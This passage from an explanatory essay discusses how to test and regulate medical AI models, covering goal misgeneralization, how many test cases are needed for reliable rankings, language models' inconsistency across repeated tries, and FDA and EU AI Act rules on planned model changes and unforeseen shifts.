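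In the experiments, methods that seek out settings with high regret resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on randomly varied settings, though they didn't always find the best solution. These methods need a simulator that can produce the settings that reveal the problem, and realistic patients are much harder to simulate than game levels. Cooke and colleagues came closer to this in medicine by training on edited X-rays, but this left the model prone to missing a second disease. Since fixing one weakness can create another, developers still have to test the finished model.

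### How many cases a test needs

By the Spearman–Brown formula, a test needs 36 cases to rank doctors with a reliability of 0.8 if the correlation between results on different cases is 0.1, 16 if it is 0.2, and 10 if it is 0.3. If scores follow a bell curve, two tests with that reliability would put a random pair of doctors in the same order only about 80% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, a reliability of 0.95 takes 76 cases, and two such tests would still order about 10% of pairs differently.

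These numbers are a minimum for AI systems, because the correlations come from doctors, who have had similar training, and a machine's skills may be more uneven. On Taiwanese professional exams in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), one model scored 97% to 98% in clinical medicine but 43% to 50% in a group of subjects that included tax law and civil procedure. This gap is a reason to test a system on each subject for which people plan to use it, though it doesn't show that the model's medical knowledge is uneven.

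A test that ranks candidates well can also miss a dangerous fault. If a system fails badly with 2% of patients, a test of 36 cases has a 48% chance of including no such failure. A target usually covers many combinations of conditions. Five hospitals, two types of scanner and three age groups make 30 combinations, and testing 16 cases in each would take 480 cases.

Researchers can check how stable a ranking of models is by randomly resampling the test problems, without relying on a correlation measured in doctors. *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of materials science, resampled its problems 10,000 times and ranked five general-purpose models each time. GPT-6 Astra came first in 97% of the resamples. A test's difficulty matters as well as its length. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older, easier test but differed by 18.7 points on FrontierMat. Resampling can't reveal a weakness that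 none of the problems test, so researchers still need to choose unfamiliar cases deliberately.

### Right once and right every time

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a single try may not show how dependable they are. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants.

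The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%.

A model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, so repetition alone explains part of this drop. The results don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries.

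The top five models solved every family when one success in four tries was enough, so most of their failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. Taking the majority answer from several tries could therefore help. If errors are unrelated, the majority answer from three tries at 97% accuracy is right 99.7% of the time. But Kim and colleagues found that models often repeated the same wrong diagnosis, which a majority vote can't correct. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers on the easy questions, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A target for a language model that reads X-rays should therefore specify how often the model must repeat a correct answer when shown the same image again.

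### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical software for an *intended use*, which corresponds roughly to the first two parts of the target. Manufacturers can also ask for advance permission to change a model. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

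In the December 2024 version of this guidance, FDA wanted acceptance criteria set in advance and test data that generally come from several sites not used for training. Suitable changes include retraining on new data or adding another model of scanner, as long as the device keeps its intended use. The pneumonia model's maker could therefore plan to add a scanner to the list, but using the scores to decide who goes home would probably need a new application. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan will generally be breaking the law if it sells the device.

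Such a plan covers changes the manufacturer intends to make to the model. Patients and hospitals also change without anyone planning it, and a new disease would enter the plan only if the manufacturer chose to retrain the model in response. FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use has been in draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to finish it by autumn 2027.

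The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to planned changes. As adopted in 2024, it requires the provider of a high-risk system to state the system's intended purpose. A system that continues to learn doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the EU has since extended the compliance deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but the requirements for risk management, data governance and human oversight stay the same. European Parliament Research (2025), in *AI Act*, expects the Act to take full effect in 2028.

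Neither approach fits a general-purpose language model easily, because people can ask it almost anything. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a proposal to evaluate generative AI medical devices somewhat as medical boards evaluate doctors. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as explaining that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" to test in the traditional way. Manufacturers would test the finished product on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical conditions. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the proposal is for discussion and doesn't change any rules.

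### Changes that nobody thought of

The main objection to writing a target at all comes from the same difficulty the FDA has. If nobody can list every change in advance, the list will leave out the ones that matter most. For example, a team writing a target for a pneumonia model in 2018 would not have named COVID-19.

But the team could have described the *kind* of change. "New lung diseases are not covered" applies to COVID-19 without naming it, and a rule for adjusting to the local base rate works for rates that no hospital has yet seen. The team can also require the system to defer on everything outside the target's stated range, so that a case the team overlooked leads to caution instead of a confident guess.

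That reply works only if someone notices that the range no longer applies. Software can easily recognize an unlisted scanner, but if different kinds of patients start going to a listed one, the hospital can detect the change only by continuing to compare predictions with confirmed diagnoses.

Medical boards license doctors after exams and supervised practice, even though nobody has listed every patient those doctors will meet. Exams are weaker evidence about machines, because a machine that passes may misunderstand things in ways that people don't. Supervised practice transfers better. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one option, "shadow deployment", in which a device runs on real cases without affecting anyone's care. This would reveal many unexpected failures at little risk, but not those that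 begin only when doctors act on the predictions.

The FDA has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if manufacturers monitor their devices closely afterwards, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. Monitoring catches a failure only after it has affected patients. That may be acceptable for a model that changes the order in which radiologists read X-rays, if they still read all of them the same day, but it is much harder to justify for one used to send patients home.

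Even an incomplete target can be proved wrong, which is hard to do with a general claim that a system understands pneumonia. D'Amour and colleagues, following earlier work, call such a target a contract that stress tests can falsify. If the model misses a patient with pneumonia, the hospital can check whether the target covered that patient. If so, the model needs repair. Otherwise, the hospital has to change how it uses the model or gather the evidence needed to extend the target.
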